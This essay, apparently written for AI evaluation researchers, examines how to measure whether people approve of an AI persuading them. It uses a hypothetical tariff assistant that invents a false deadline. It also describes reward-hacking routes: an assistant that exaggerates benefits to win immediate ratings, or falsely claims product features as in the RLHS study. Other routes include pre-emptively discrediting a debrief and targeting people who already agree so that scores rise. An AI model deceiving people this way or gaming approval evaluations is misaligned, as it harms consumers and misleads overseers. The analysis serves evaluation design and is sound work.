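Many people may not have cared. The average book in the catalog cost $7.40, yet about 62% of people in the persuasion groups preferred a dollar even before the debriefing. In a pilot, nearly everyone took the cash when it was $2. Most people who kept their book therefore probably valued it at between one and two dollars, which gave them little reason to reconsider. The other 62% could not use this measure to object after the debriefing, because they had already turned the book down.

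People who kept their choice may also have become attached to it. Those who did endorse something may have endorsed the book rather than the persuasion, since a novel can be good even if an AI was told to recommend it. Another experiment shows that a choice can be weak evidence of endorsement. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, offered people two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better than the other. A chatbot that promoted the worse fund reduced the share of people who chose the better one by almost 30 percentage points. Anyone who kept the worse fund would be keeping a choice that no investor should want on reflection.

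The result for the group with "Sponsored" labels is hard to explain under any reading. These people knew from the start that the AI would promote some of the books, but their keeping rate fell as much as in the other persuasion groups. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people learned more from the debriefing, which presented the experiment as a study of manipulation by AI, than from the labels. Some people may also have switched because the debriefing implied that they should.

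Evaluators could separate some of these readings by offering some people 25 cents to give up the book, others $1 and others $3. Indifferent people will accept almost any sum. Repeating the offers after the explanation would show roughly how much it had reduced the book's value to people. Attachment is harder to isolate, because someone attached to a choice will also refuse small sums.

For the tariff, the equivalent is to offer free cancellation right after the explanation. Keeping and cancelling should take the same effort, say one click each. If households have to telephone to cancel, the evaluators will count inertia as approval. An offer made after several bills have arrived would mostly measure how the tariff turned out.

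### Which people the AI moved

The keeping rates have a further problem, because they cover everyone in each group, including people who had chosen an unsponsored book. Even among those who chose a sponsored one, many would have done so anyway. If the AI pushed nobody away from sponsored books, the share of sponsored choices that it caused is:

(61.2 − 26.8) / 61.2 ≈ 56%

The other 44% would have chosen a sponsored book even if the AI had only placed it first. Nobody can tell which group a person belongs to, because each person had only one kind of conversation. If the AI put some people off sponsored books, the share it persuaded to choose one must be higher than 56%, because it also had to make up for the people it put off.

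This makes the loss of one keeper in seven hard to interpret. In the group where the AI persuaded without labels or instructions to hide the persuasion, 152 people kept their book at first, and debriefing reduced that number by 21. If people with sponsored books were as likely to keep them as everyone else, about 93 of the keepers had a sponsored book, and about 52 of those had it because of the AI. The share of these 52 people who changed their minds could range from none, if the whole loss came from other people, to two in five, if it all came from them.

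An approval score for the tariff has the same gap. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 households that talk to the deadline assistant switch, compared with 100 of 1,000 similar households that talk to a neutral one. Then the deadline assistant caused about 200 of its 300 switches. If 120 of the 300 households approve, the score is 40%, but approval among the 200 that switched because of the assistant could be anywhere from 10% to 60%. It is 10% if all 100 households that would have switched anyway approve, perhaps because the deadline made no difference to them, since that leaves only 20 approvals among the 200. It is 60% if all 120 approvals come from the 200.

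### How small effects flatter the persuader

The fewer people a persuader moves, the less its score depends on them. If *m* is the share of the people questioned whom the persuader moved, then:

score = *m* × (approval among moved people) + (1 − *m*) × (approval among unmoved people)

A field experiment with 3,160 people suggests that *m* may often be tiny (Kalla, 2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*). For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single conversation with one that openly tried to persuade them. The stealth chatbot shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation by 0.36. On a yes-or-no policy question, those effects are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

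Suppose 40% of people would have sided with the chatbot without any persuasion. If open persuasion raises that to 61%, the chatbot has moved about a third of the people on its side. If stealth persuasion raises it to only 41%, the chatbot has moved one person in 41. Now suppose that 30% of the people either chatbot moved approve of its method, compared with 80% of those who would have sided with it anyway. An evaluator who questioned everyone on the chatbot's side would report 63% approval for the open chatbot and 79% for the stealth one. The stealth chatbot would score better only because it persuaded almost no one.

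A developer could exploit this by sending the persuader to people who already agree with it, without making the persuasion any more legitimate. The deadline assistant could look for households that were about to switch anyway. Those households would probably forgive the false deadline, and their verdicts would raise the assistant's score.

Evaluators can't tell from a person's answers alone whether the AI moved them, because some people would give a different answer the second time without any persuasion. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a study of a chatbot that adapted to people's physiological signals, classified each conversation by whether the person's attitude moved towards the chatbot's position, moved away or stayed the same. With labels like these, if 30% of a control group moved towards the chatbot's position by chance and 50% of the group exposed to persuasion did, 60% of the people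 labelled as "moved" in the second group might owe the label to chance. Counting only large shifts would reduce the noise, but would also exclude people whom the persuader had moved a little.

### A control group, and verdicts from everyone

The evaluators need a control group, and they should ask everyone who talked to the persuader for a verdict, whether or not they switched.

Evaluators need a control group to estimate how many people the persuader moved. They have to assign people to it at random and decide what the control assistant does. In the book experiment, comparing the persuading AI with the AI that placed sponsored books first measures the effect of the persuading AI's sales talk. Comparing it with the search engine, where 22.4% chose a sponsored book, also includes the effect of using a chatbot, and raises the estimated share of sponsored choices that the AI caused from 56%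 to 63%. For the tariff, a sensible control would be an assistant that gives the terms and answers questions without recommending anything.

Asking everyone keeps the comparison between assistants fair. Random assignment makes the 1,000 households that talk to the usage assistant similar to the 1,000 that talk to the deadline assistant, but the 300 that switch in each group may still differ. The deadline assistant may persuade anxious households and the usage assistant careful ones, and anxious households might judge any salesperson differently. Comparing only the households that switched would therefore not show whether a difference in verdicts came from the method or from the kind of household it persuades. Households that refused to switch were also told the false deadline, and their verdicts matter too.

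Including everyone worsens the dilution because it adds even more unmoved people to the sample. The best remedy is to report numbers of households as well as percentages. Of the deadline assistant's 300 switchers, 180 object to its method. At most 100 of those 180 would have switched anyway, so at least 80 of every 1,000 households that talked to the assistant switched because of it and object to how it persuaded them. Adding people who already agreed cannot hide those 80 households as long as the assistant moves the same number of households and the evaluators keep counting them.

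Detecting small effects also requires very large samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point difference like the one from stealth persuasion, evaluators would need nearly 40,000 people in each group. When they cannot show that a persuader influenced anyone, they should report that and treat the approval score as a judgment of the attempt to persuade.

### Other comparisons for the verdicts

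Approval of 60% is hard to judge by itself, because some people object to any sales assistant and others to none. So people in the control group should also receive an explanation, in the same format, and answer the same questions. In the book experiment, debriefing reduced keeping by 5.2 points when the AI had pushed the sponsored books and by 3.2 points when it had described every book neutrally. The 2-point difference has a standard error of about 1.7, so it could easily be due to chance. Much of the fall may have been a reaction to learning that some books were sponsored, or to hearing the question again, rather than to the sales talk.

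Evaluators could also describe the method to households that have not talked to either assistant and ask whether they would agree to an assistant using it on them. This is a better test of prior agreement than asking households that have already switched, which have to imagine what they would have said and may want to defend their choice. An assistant could even ask for real permission before it tries to persuade anyone. *Just the Facts* (2026), an experiment on talking people out of conspiracy theories, found that telling people in advance that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect, and belief still fell by 9.1 points. Removing the AI's evidence and counterarguments weakened the effect sharply. An honest persuader may therefore lose little by asking first, although in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment a fuller warning halved the effect of a chatbot that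 also argued mostly from evidence. The deadline assistant could not ask honestly and still work, because people would not rush to meet a deadline they knew was invented.

Evaluators can also compare the views and choices people end up with, instead of what they say about the method. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes judging an AI's influence against deliberative opinion polling, in which people study balanced material and discuss an issue before giving their views. In its experiment, 4,088 Americans discussed 65 policy proposals. For the tariff, evaluators could give some households a full price comparison and a week to think. If 35% of them switched, an assistant that got 30% to switch would at least not be persuading a larger share of people than wanted the tariff on reflection. The deadline assistant could pass this test too, since a tariff can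 be worth having even if the salesperson lied. The comparison can therefore complement people's verdicts on the method but not replace them.

### People who defend their choice

People can be sincere about their reasons and still be wrong about them. In a 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected. People usually failed to notice and explained why they preferred a face they had not chosen, an effect called choice blindness. Memory can also favor past choices. Mara Mather, Eldar Shafir and Marcia Johnson reported in 2000 that when people recalled a choice, they tended to attribute good features to the option they had picked and bad features to the one they had rejected.

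Both studies suggest caution about what households say after they have switched, though neither involved AI persuasion or approval of a method. A household might honestly report that it chose the tariff for its night-time price when it had signed because of the false Friday deadline. It would then see the deadline as harmless and approve. Evaluators can guard against this by asking the household before the conversation what matters to it in a tariff, and by showing it the transcript before it gives a verdict. A household that reads that it signed two minutes after the fourth mention of Friday, and never asked about prices, will find it harder to remember making a careful comparison.

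Self-justification is harder to deal with because the household may see the facts clearly and still not want to feel fooled. One test is to tell half of the households about the free cancellation before they give their verdict and the other half afterwards. Households that know they can cancel have less need to defend their choice, so lower approval among them would suggest that some of the other half's approval was self-justification. The test is imperfect because an offer to cancel may make households suspect that something is wrong.

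### People who try to please the evaluator

Households may also say what they think the evaluator wants to hear, which could push approval either way. A customer may be polite about a company's assistant when the company is asking, while a household that has just read a list of falsehoods may assume it is supposed to object. Costello and colleagues cite evidence that such effects are not a serious problem in online experiments. They also point out that people argued into a conspiracy theory believed it more but became little more willing to post in its favor, whereas a wish to please should have increased both. This is reassuring about beliefs, but people asked for a moral judgment straight after an explanation of wrongdoing get a much clearer hint about which answer is expected.

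Evaluators can measure how much hints affect approval by adding one deliberately. They could tell some households, chosen at random, that most people are expected to approve, and others that most are expected to object. If approval differs by 3 points between the two groups, the weaker hints in an ordinary survey are unlikely to matter much. If it differs by 25 points, the score is sensitive to hints. Evaluators should use a small separate sample for this and tell those households afterwards why they were given the hint.

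The interviewer should be neutral, so neither the persuader nor the company that runs it should ask the questions. An assistant that has spent ten minutes being friendly and then asks "Were you comfortable with how I helped you today?" will probably get a kinder answer than a stranger would. A human interviewer can also influence people through tone of voice, so it helps if the interviewer doesn't know which assistant the household talked to. A written form removes the influence of tone but makes it harder to notice that someone is confused.

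Anonymity matters most when people depend on the company. A household that worries about its electricity contract may not want to say that its supplier's assistant lied. But evaluators who plan to question the same households again need a way to identify them. An outside body could hold the names, give each household a code, and pass only totals to the company.

When the stakes are real, people lose something by answering insincerely. In the donation experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, people who gave to charity lost part of a real bonus, and in the book experiment anyone who gave up the book to make a point really lost it. For an approval-based evaluation, both measures have the weakness that the stakes are tied to the outcome of the persuasion and not to its method. A household that likes its cheap tariff cannot act on its objection to the lie without losing the tariff.

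One possible solution is to let households keep the tariff and decide separately what happens to the sales commission. Each household could choose whether £5 goes to the company behind the assistant or to a charity. Some might withhold it from the company just because they prefer charities to electricity companies, so evaluators would offer the same choice to households that had talked to the neutral assistant and compare the two groups. They could also charge a small amount, such as 50p, for withholding the money, so that only households with a real objection would do it. This proposal would still need testing on assistants whose methods the evaluators already know.

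## How long to wait before explaining and asking

On the evening of the conversation, a household can't yet judge the effect on its bills. Three months later it has seen the bills, but it may have forgotten that the Friday deadline was false. Evaluators have to decide both when to explain and when to ask, and the delay consists of three separate waits.

| Wait | Memory | Emotion | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
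| From the conversation to the explanation | The household forgets what the assistant said | The good mood of a friendly chat wears off | The household goes on believing in the deadline |
| From the explanation to the verdict | The household forgets the explanation | Anger or embarrassment cools | The household can look up the tariff or ask a friend |
| From switching to the bills | The reasons for switching fade | Relief or disappointment about money takes over | The household learns what the tariff costs |

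The entries on emotion are the least certain. *When guilt works*, a meta-analysis of guilt appeals, found that their effects weakened over time. This suggests that an assistant that uses guilt has most of its influence early on. Anger at a persuader could change differently over time.

For the tariff, the waits fit into a calendar like this one:

| Day | What happens to the household |
|---|---|
| 0 | It talks to the deadline assistant and switches. It could read the explanation within minutes. |
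| 1 | It has slept on the explanation and could give a verdict. |
| 14 | In Britain and the European Union, its ordinary legal right to cancel runs out. |
| 35 | The first bill arrives. |
| 95 | The third bill arrives. |
| 365 | It has paid for a full year, including a winter. |

Evaluators can choose any day to give the explanation and ask the question. If they do so before the bills arrive, they may be able to tell the household roughly how much the bills will be.

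### Rating advice before and after the outcome

Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate or compare answers and training favors whatever they prefer. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied what goes wrong when people give this feedback before they know how the advice worked out. They distinguish two ways of valuing a conversation. Its foresight value is how well the person expects things to go, given what they believe after talking to the AI. Its hindsight value is how well things should go according to a model of the world that the AI's words have not influenced. In simplified notation:

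foresight value = Σ *b*(*s*) × *U*(*s*)

hindsight value = Σ *p*(*s*) × *U*(*s*)

Here *s* is a possible outcome and *U*(*s*) is its value to the person. The probability the person gives *s* after the conversation is *b*(*s*), and the probability from the separate model is *p*(*s*).

Suppose the new tariff is equally likely to save a household £100 over the year or cost it £60 more. Its hindsight value is 0.5 × £100 − 0.5 × £60 = £20. If the assistant convinces the household that a saving is 90% likely, the foresight value rises to 0.9 × £100 − 0.1 × £60 = £84. Feedback given before the bills arrive rewards the assistant for the extra £64, although the household is no better off. The assistant could also earn better feedback by finding a better tariff, but exaggerating is usually easier.

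Liang and colleagues first tested this with simulated customers. They trained small language models as advisers on shopping, restaurants and online courses, and used a larger model to play the customers and simulate what happened next. If a shopper needed a television with 8K resolution, for example, buying one without it scored −1, buying nothing scored 0, and buying a suitable one scored up to 1, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable option. When one model was trained on ratings given straight after the conversation, its average rating reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers scored −0.71 on average. When the same model was trained on ratings given after the simulated outcome, its average rating was lower, at 0.41, but its customers scored 0.18. In one example, the model trained on immediate ratings claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution,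 while the model trained with hindsight correctly said that neither did.

The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with chatbots trained in these two ways. Each person received a requirement, questioned the chatbot about the products, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return what they had bought. The researchers counted a return as regret.

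| The chatbot had learned from | Rating before the outcome | Rating after | Score for the choice | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings after simulated outcomes | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

An evaluator who asked only before the outcome would have judged the two chatbots about equally good. Participants gave their ratings before and after the outcome in the same session, without living with the television for three months, so the drop of more than a point came from information rather than the passage of time.

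This suggests that evaluators can avoid much of the wait for the bills. They could use a household's past meter readings to calculate what it would have paid on the old and new tariffs, then show it both totals. The estimate would be imperfect, but so were the simulated outcomes in the training experiments. Even when Liang and colleagues had the small model simulate the outcomes itself, its customers' average score rose from −0.71 to 0.12. Simulation errors do some harm, but the assistant can't benefit from them as long as the simulation doesn't depend on what the assistant told the customer.

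The estimate should cover more than the first bill. Liang and colleagues show that if a person looks only *N* steps ahead when comparing two AI systems, the resulting error is at most

*γ*^(*N*+1) × (*r*ₘₐₓ − *r*ₘᵢₙ) / (1 − *γ*)

where *γ* is the weight of each step relative to the one before, and *r*ₘₐₓ and *r*ₘᵢₙ are the best and worst results possible in a single step. If each month counts for 90% as much as the previous one, the limit shrinks by 10% with every extra month and takes about seven months to halve. One summer bill says little about a tariff that is expensive in winter.

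The shopping study differs from an approval-based evaluation because the researchers assigned the requirements and people rated their satisfaction with a service. When a buyer learned that the television lacked 8K resolution, they discovered both the bad outcome and the chatbot's false claim. A household couldn't tell from an electricity bill whether the Friday deadline was real, and if the bill is low, they may never wonder about it. Hindsight is enough to reveal a lie about what a product does, but people need an explanation to learn that the chatbot lied about when an offer ends.

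Good news about money can also distract a household from the question about method, as a good novel may have done in the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues. Evaluators who want a verdict on the method should ask the household for it after the explanation and before the estimate, then ask again once the household has seen the figures. A large change would show that money is influencing the verdict.

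### Opinions have no bill

If an AI persuades someone that inheritance tax is unjust, waiting a month won't show whether they were right. Some opinions rest on predictions, such as that a tax cut will create jobs, but the evidence may take years to arrive and people may still disagree about it. An opinion can also lead to a donation or a quarrel that the person later regrets, but this shows only that acting on the opinion had bad consequences.

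Evaluators can still reveal which of the AI's claims were false, what it left out, and the best arguments on the other side. This information reversed AI-induced conspiracy beliefs in experiments by Costello and Pelrine's team, and people can read it on the day of the conversation. It is a worse substitute for hindsight than an estimate of the bills, because whoever chooses the opposing arguments could choose them badly. When a dispute is purely about values, there may be nothing to correct.

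For opinions, the main reason to wait would be to let the conversation's influence wear off before asking people to judge it. Waiting is only practical if the influence fades reasonably soon.

### How long AI persuasion lasts

Researchers have waited between a week and ten months before following up with participants. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo argue with 2,190 Americans against a conspiracy theory each of them believed. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study led by Hackenburg, GPT-4o argued for political positions with British adults. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 1,104 Democrats chatted with a bot for five minutes, either about how Republicans think about environmental policy or about cats and dogs. In *Brief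 chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people discuss examples of bad behavior with a chatbot that pushed them to judge the behavior more strictly or more leniently.

| Study | What the AI changed | Time until follow-up | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Synthetic Contact* | Warmth towards the other party | 1 week | About a third |
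| Teng and colleagues | Moral judgments | 2 weeks | All of it |
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion* | Political attitudes | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| Costello, Pennycook and Rand | Belief in a conspiracy theory | 2 months | All of it |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Attitudes to policies | 5 to 10 months | 14% |

Other effects were no longer detectable at follow-up. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) reports no lasting change in its main outcomes. When Hackenburg's team gave people another chance to donate about four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, they could no longer detect any effect of either the AI or the canvassers.

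Of the two results with no fading, the conspiracy study's deserves more trust. The study was large, and Nieman Lab quotes its finding that the effect "persisted undiminished for at least 2 months". Many participants had learned facts that counted against their theory, and a fact can stay convincing for as long as someone remembers it. The moral study had only 47 people left at follow-up. The claim in its abstract that the effect strengthened over the two weeks refers to standardized effect sizes. When the chatbot had argued for leniency, average immorality ratings on a nine-point scale fell from 7.48 to 6.98 after the conversation and to 6.81 two weeks later. The last drop could easily be due to chance, and ratings also fell by about 0.2 points after neutral conversations.

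The effect of persuasion on political attitudes seems to fade quickly at first and then slowly. If it kept losing 60% of its strength every month, almost nothing would be left after ten months, but Hackenburg's team still found 14% of it. These figures come from two separate experiments with different models, so they give only a rough idea of the curve. They suggest that waiting a month could remove a large part of the influence, and that each month after that would remove much less.

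All these figures describe opinions, but an approval verdict would be distorted by a household's goodwill towards the assistant, which could fade faster than its belief in the tariff or outlast it. Goodwill would therefore be worth measuring directly, for instance by having households rate how much they trust the assistant on the day and again a month later, without an explanation in between. Because this would leave them misled for a month, the experiment should use harmless falsehoods and imaginary purchases.

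### How a warning wears off

Waiting also weakens the explanation. During the Second World War, Carl Hovland and other psychologists showed American soldiers an army propaganda film. The film's effect on opinions was larger after nine weeks than after five days. They called this delayed gain a sleeper effect, and Hovland later tried to explain it by how people remember sources. Someone who learns that a strong argument came from an unreliable source may discount it at first, but later remember the argument without connecting it to the reason for doubt. Psychologists call that reason a discounting cue, and the explanation in an approval-based evaluation is one when it reveals something discreditable.

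*The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) combined 72 sets of results. On average, people who had received a discounting cue became more persuaded over time by only 0.08 standard deviations, and people who had never seen the message moved just as much. Messages from trusted sources became less persuasive by 0.21 standard deviations over similar intervals. So a discredited message usually stays about as persuasive as it was at first, while a trusted one loses some of its effect.

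A real gain of about 0.25 standard deviations appeared when the cue came after the message and people had both the ability and a reason to think about the message. The effect tended to be larger in experiments where fewer people remembered the cue. Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues, whose 1988 experiments supplied some of this evidence, produced the effect reliably when people noted the important arguments, received the cue after the message, and rated the communicator's trustworthiness immediately afterwards.

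An approval-based evaluation comes close to meeting those conditions. A household choosing a tariff has good reason to follow the assistant's arguments. It learns that the deadline was false only after the conversation, and evaluators then ask the household to judge the assistant. Three weeks later, it may remember the deadline as real and feel pleased that it signed up in time.

The effect may be weaker here. Most people in the meta-analysis were students, the typical group had fewer than 30 members, and many messages were about subjects they cared little about. Researchers often gave a one-line disclaimer or a note about the source, whereas a good explanation corrects the false claim in detail and a comprehension check makes people use that correction. But the effects of modern warnings commonly fade too. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* reports that warnings on fake news helped briefly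 before partisan bias returned.

Experiments with AI offer little evidence either way. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) found that a debunking conversation affected later beliefs through the immediate change it made, with no significant additional delayed effect. The experiment included no cue discrediting the AI, so it did not test what happens as the effect of an explanation fades. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) reports a possible delayed gain among people who had argued against their own side with an AI's help, but its follow-up sample was too small to confirm it.

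### Asking early, asking late and explaining again

Evaluators want to question a household after the assistant's influence has worn off but while the household still remembers the explanation clearly. Waiting cannot achieve both, because the influence and the memory fade together. Both are strong on the first evening, but after three months both may be weak, and the household would be judging a conversation it barely remembers using an explanation it has mostly forgotten.

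Forgetting can also raise the score by itself. Let *r* be the share of households that still remember that the deadline was false. Suppose 30% of those that remember approve of the assistant, compared with 80% of those that have forgotten:

approval = *r* × 30% + (1 − *r*) × 80%

Approval is 35% if 90% of households remember on the first evening, and 55% if only half remember a month later. The score rises 20 points even though no household has changed its opinion of false deadlines. An evaluator might interpret the increase as forgiveness, which the company would certainly prefer.

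The obvious remedy is to show the explanation again just before asking. Herbert Kelman and Hovland tried something similar in a 1953 experiment. According to Kumkale and Albarracín's summary, people reminded of the untrustworthy source before the delayed test became less persuaded over time (−0.21 standard deviations), while people without the reminder became slightly more persuaded (0.11). The difference is in the expected direction, but either change could be due to chance. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* provides newer support. In one of its studies, people read a protective message about climate misinformation, and some read it again about ten days later, before a test at 30 days. Overall, the paper concludes that boosters aimed at memory make the protection last longer. Both lines of work measured beliefs, not whether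 people approved of how someone had persuaded them.

Repetition may bring back some of the original anger, which is a problem if the evaluators waited for it to fade. Like re-explaining after a failed comprehension check, it may also suggest that the evaluators want complaints. Some people will get bored and stop replying.

Even so, showing households the explanation again is better than asking for a verdict from memory. The text should be the same as before, since new wording would make the verdicts hard to compare. Evaluators can measure the effect of repetition by showing the explanation again to a random half of the households and questioning the other half from memory. If 150 households in each half reply and approval is near 50%, evaluators would have a good chance of detecting a difference of about 16 points, so they would probably notice a rise like the one in the example. They should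 offer the second half the explanation again after it has answered.

For a decision like the tariff, one night may be a reasonable compromise for the gap between the first explanation and the first verdict. The household has time to calm down and talk to someone, and it is unlikely to forget a paragraph it read the day before. This is a guess based on related research, and evaluators could easily check it by asking half of the households the same evening and half the next day. If the two groups give the same answers, asking the same evening is simpler and loses fewer people.

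### Cooling-off periods

Consumer law already gives people time to reconsider certain purchases. The European Union's Consumer Rights Directive usually lets consumers withdraw within 14 days, without giving a reason, from purchases made at a distance or from a salesperson at the door. British law has a similar rule. The US Federal Trade Commission's Cooling-Off Rule allows three business days for many sales made at a buyer's home but does not cover purchases made entirely online or by telephone.

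The start date of a cooling-off period greatly affects what buyers can learn before it ends. For goods ordered online, the European period normally runs from delivery, so buyers can look at a television before deciding whether to return it. For an electricity contract, it runs from the day the household agrees, and the 14 days end about three weeks before the first bill. The household gets time to calm down but learns little new.

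People seem to use these rights rarely. Jeff Sovern, an American law professor, surveyed businesses covered by cooling-off rules and reported in 2014 that few of their customers cancelled. Businesses may be biased sources, and low numbers have several possible causes. Most customers may be content. Others may not know about the right, put off the paperwork, or still believe what the salesperson told them. The last possibility matters most for an approval-based evaluation, because a cooling-off period gives people time to change their minds but doesn't give them a reason to. Households that still believe in the Friday deadline would let the 14 days pass, as satisfied households would, so a company could not fairly count their silence as approval.

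Under European law, consumers can have up to 12 extra months to withdraw from a contract if the trader fails to tell them about their right to do so, because people cannot use a right they have not heard of. On the same principle, a household in an evaluation should have its full period for free cancellation from the day it reads the explanation, regardless of when it signed the contract. The company would have to agree to this before the study begins.

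### Leaving people misled

Evaluators who delay the explanation to see how persuasion develops are choosing to leave people with false beliefs. If households that used the deadline assistant only learn the truth when their third bill arrives, they will have paid for three months and lost their ordinary right to cancel. Some may have told their neighbors to hurry before Friday. Their verdicts may then be harsher because the evaluators kept quiet, and nobody could tell how much of their anger the assistant had caused.

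A University of Zurich team's experiment on Reddit shows how badly late disclosure can go. The researchers wanted to test AI persuasion outside paid surveys, where participants know they are being observed. They chose r/ChangeMyView, a forum where members post opinions and invite others to argue against them. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that AI-run accounts posted 1,783 comments, and that the team counted how often members awarded the symbol the forum uses to mark a changed mind. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that the accounts' invented identities included a sexual assault survivor and a trauma counselor.

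According to Simon Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, the experiment ran from November 2024 to March 2025. The forum's moderators made it public in late April. Someone who confided in the supposed trauma counselor in November could have waited about five months to learn that no such person existed. Members had not given informed consent to take part in any study, which was one of the main criticisms in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The university stood by its approval of the study, although the lead researcher received a warning.

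The team had a serious scientific reason for secrecy, since people who know they are talking to a persuasive AI may behave differently. Human researchers also reviewed each comment for harmful content before posting it, but the comments still came from a false identity, and a member who learns the truth months later can no longer reconsider the conversation while it is fresh. An approval-based evaluation has less need for secrecy. Its participants can agree in advance to a study in which an AI may try to influence them and may say untrue things, and they can learn the details as soon as they make their choice.

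The procedure that worked best for Clayton and Porter's team also included prompt debriefing, so the scientific and ethical arguments mostly favor explaining soon. A long wait is hard to justify when someone has signed a real contract, acted on health advice or shared a painful experience. Evaluators who need to measure later effects can explain at once and question people later, or use hypothetical choices. One reason Liang's team gives for simulating outcomes is the difficulty of exposing real people to real consequences. If a study must delay the explanation, it should still explain well before people lose the chance to undo what they did, and the evaluators should compensate them for any loss in the meantime.

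### When the persuader knows the date

A fixed schedule makes scores easy to compare, but a company can design an offer around it. Suppose evaluators always ask for the verdict after the third bill. The company could offer a tariff that saves £10 a month for three months and costs £5 a month extra for the other nine. At the third bill, the household is £30 better off and will probably approve of the recommendation. By the end of the year, it is £15 worse off. If a developer trained the assistant on those verdicts, the assistant could learn to recommend such tariffs without anyone intending it.

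The assistant can also try to influence people's answers before they are asked. It might send a cheerful message about their savings the day before, or tell them during the sale that they will "get a standard notice about sales pressure" and can ignore it. The evaluators should have a record of every contact between the assistant and the household up to the verdict, and the explanation should mention any attempt by the assistant to discredit it in advance.

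Drawing the date at random makes both tactics harder. An outside body could assign each household its own date and keep the list from the company. But the dates have to be spread widely. With this tariff, a household is still £15 ahead after six months and breaks even only after nine, so any date in the first six months would favor the company. Even a date in the twelfth month could miss a price increase in the thirteenth if the contract continues automatically.

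An independent estimate of what the whole contract will cost is harder to exploit. On the first evening, while the household can still cancel, it would show the £15 loss, and the company could not improve the figure by moving the savings to the start of the contract. The evaluators would have to calculate it themselves from the published prices, including those that apply after the introductory offer ends.

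## Repeated follow-ups to catch regret

Evaluators who follow up only once learn only what a household thinks that day. Suppose they instead ask the day after the conversation, after the first bill and after the third. One household approves at first but no longer does by the third bill. Another regrets switching when an expensive first bill arrives in January, but is content again by the third bill in March. A third is furious about the false deadline the day after the conversation, but no longer minds by the third bill. Evaluators who asked only after the third bill would record the second and third households as satisfied, while those who asked only the day after the conversation would record the first and second as satisfied.

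### How to measure regret

Medical researchers often use the Decision Regret Scale, which Brehaut, O'Connor and colleagues (2003), in *Validation of a Decision Regret Scale*, tested on four groups of patients who had made different healthcare decisions. It has five statements, and people mark each from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree). They include "It was the right decision" and "I regret the choice that was made", as printed in *Decision Regret Scale* (2025). Researchers reverse the answers to the negative statements, so that a high number always means more regret, and convert the average to a scale from 0 to 100:

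regret score = 25 × (average answer − 1)

A household with an average of 2.2 would score 30.

The scale suits hospitals better than approval-based evaluations. People can regret how things turned out, the option they chose, or how they chose it, and only the last kind is about the persuader's method. Brehaut's team checked the scale against patients' satisfaction and health outcomes, among other things. A scale that tracks outcomes will show more regret when a tariff proves expensive, even if the assistant was honest. According to its *Decision Regret Scale* page, the Ottawa Hospital Research Institute lets anyone use the questionnaire for free but allows no changes except naming the specific decision. Evaluators would therefore have to write and test their own question about the method, such as "Do you now wish the assistant had not tried to persuade you in this way?" They should also repeat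 the acceptability question from the first verdict word for word.

*The Regret Elements Scale* presents a questionnaire that separates the feeling of regret from the thought that another choice would have been better. It also describes an earlier questionnaire by Marcatto and Ferrante (2008) that separates regret from disappointment. For example, a household can be disappointed by an unforeseen price rise without thinking it chose badly.

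Households can also show regret by switching back. If the one-click cancellation stays open throughout the study, the company's records will show who cancelled and when, even among households that have stopped answering questions, but not why.

### Turning several answers into one score

Suppose the evaluators test the usage assistant in autumn, so the third bill comes in winter, when bills are high, and the deadline assistant in spring, so the third bill comes in summer, when bills are low. For each assistant, the table shows how 100 households that talked to it might answer.

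| Verdicts over three waves | Usage assistant | Deadline assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Approved every time | 60 | 30 |
| Approved at first, objected at the end | 30 | 5 |
| Objected at first, approved at the end | 5 | 45 |
| Objected every time | 5 | 20 |

The same answers can favor either assistant, depending on how the evaluators count them. The deadline assistant wins by 75% to 65% if they count only the last answer, but the usage assistant does much better if they count everyone who ever objected, with 40% objecting compared with 70% for the deadline assistant.

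A third option is to average each household's worst answer on a graded scale. This average can rank assistants differently from the share who ever objected. For example, one assistant might bring 40 users in 100 to a worst regret score of 30, while another brings 20 in 100 to a worst score of 90, with everyone else staying at zero. The first has twice as many users with regrets, but its average worst score is 12, compared with 18 for the second.

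The share of households that ever object also grows with the number of waves. If 5% of contented households object at each wave because they misread the question or are having a bad day, 14% will have objected at least once after three waves and 46% after twelve. Evaluators can reduce these false objections by counting an objection only when a household repeats it at the next wave, but they would then miss real regret that passes quickly. Either way, they should use the same number of waves for every persuader.

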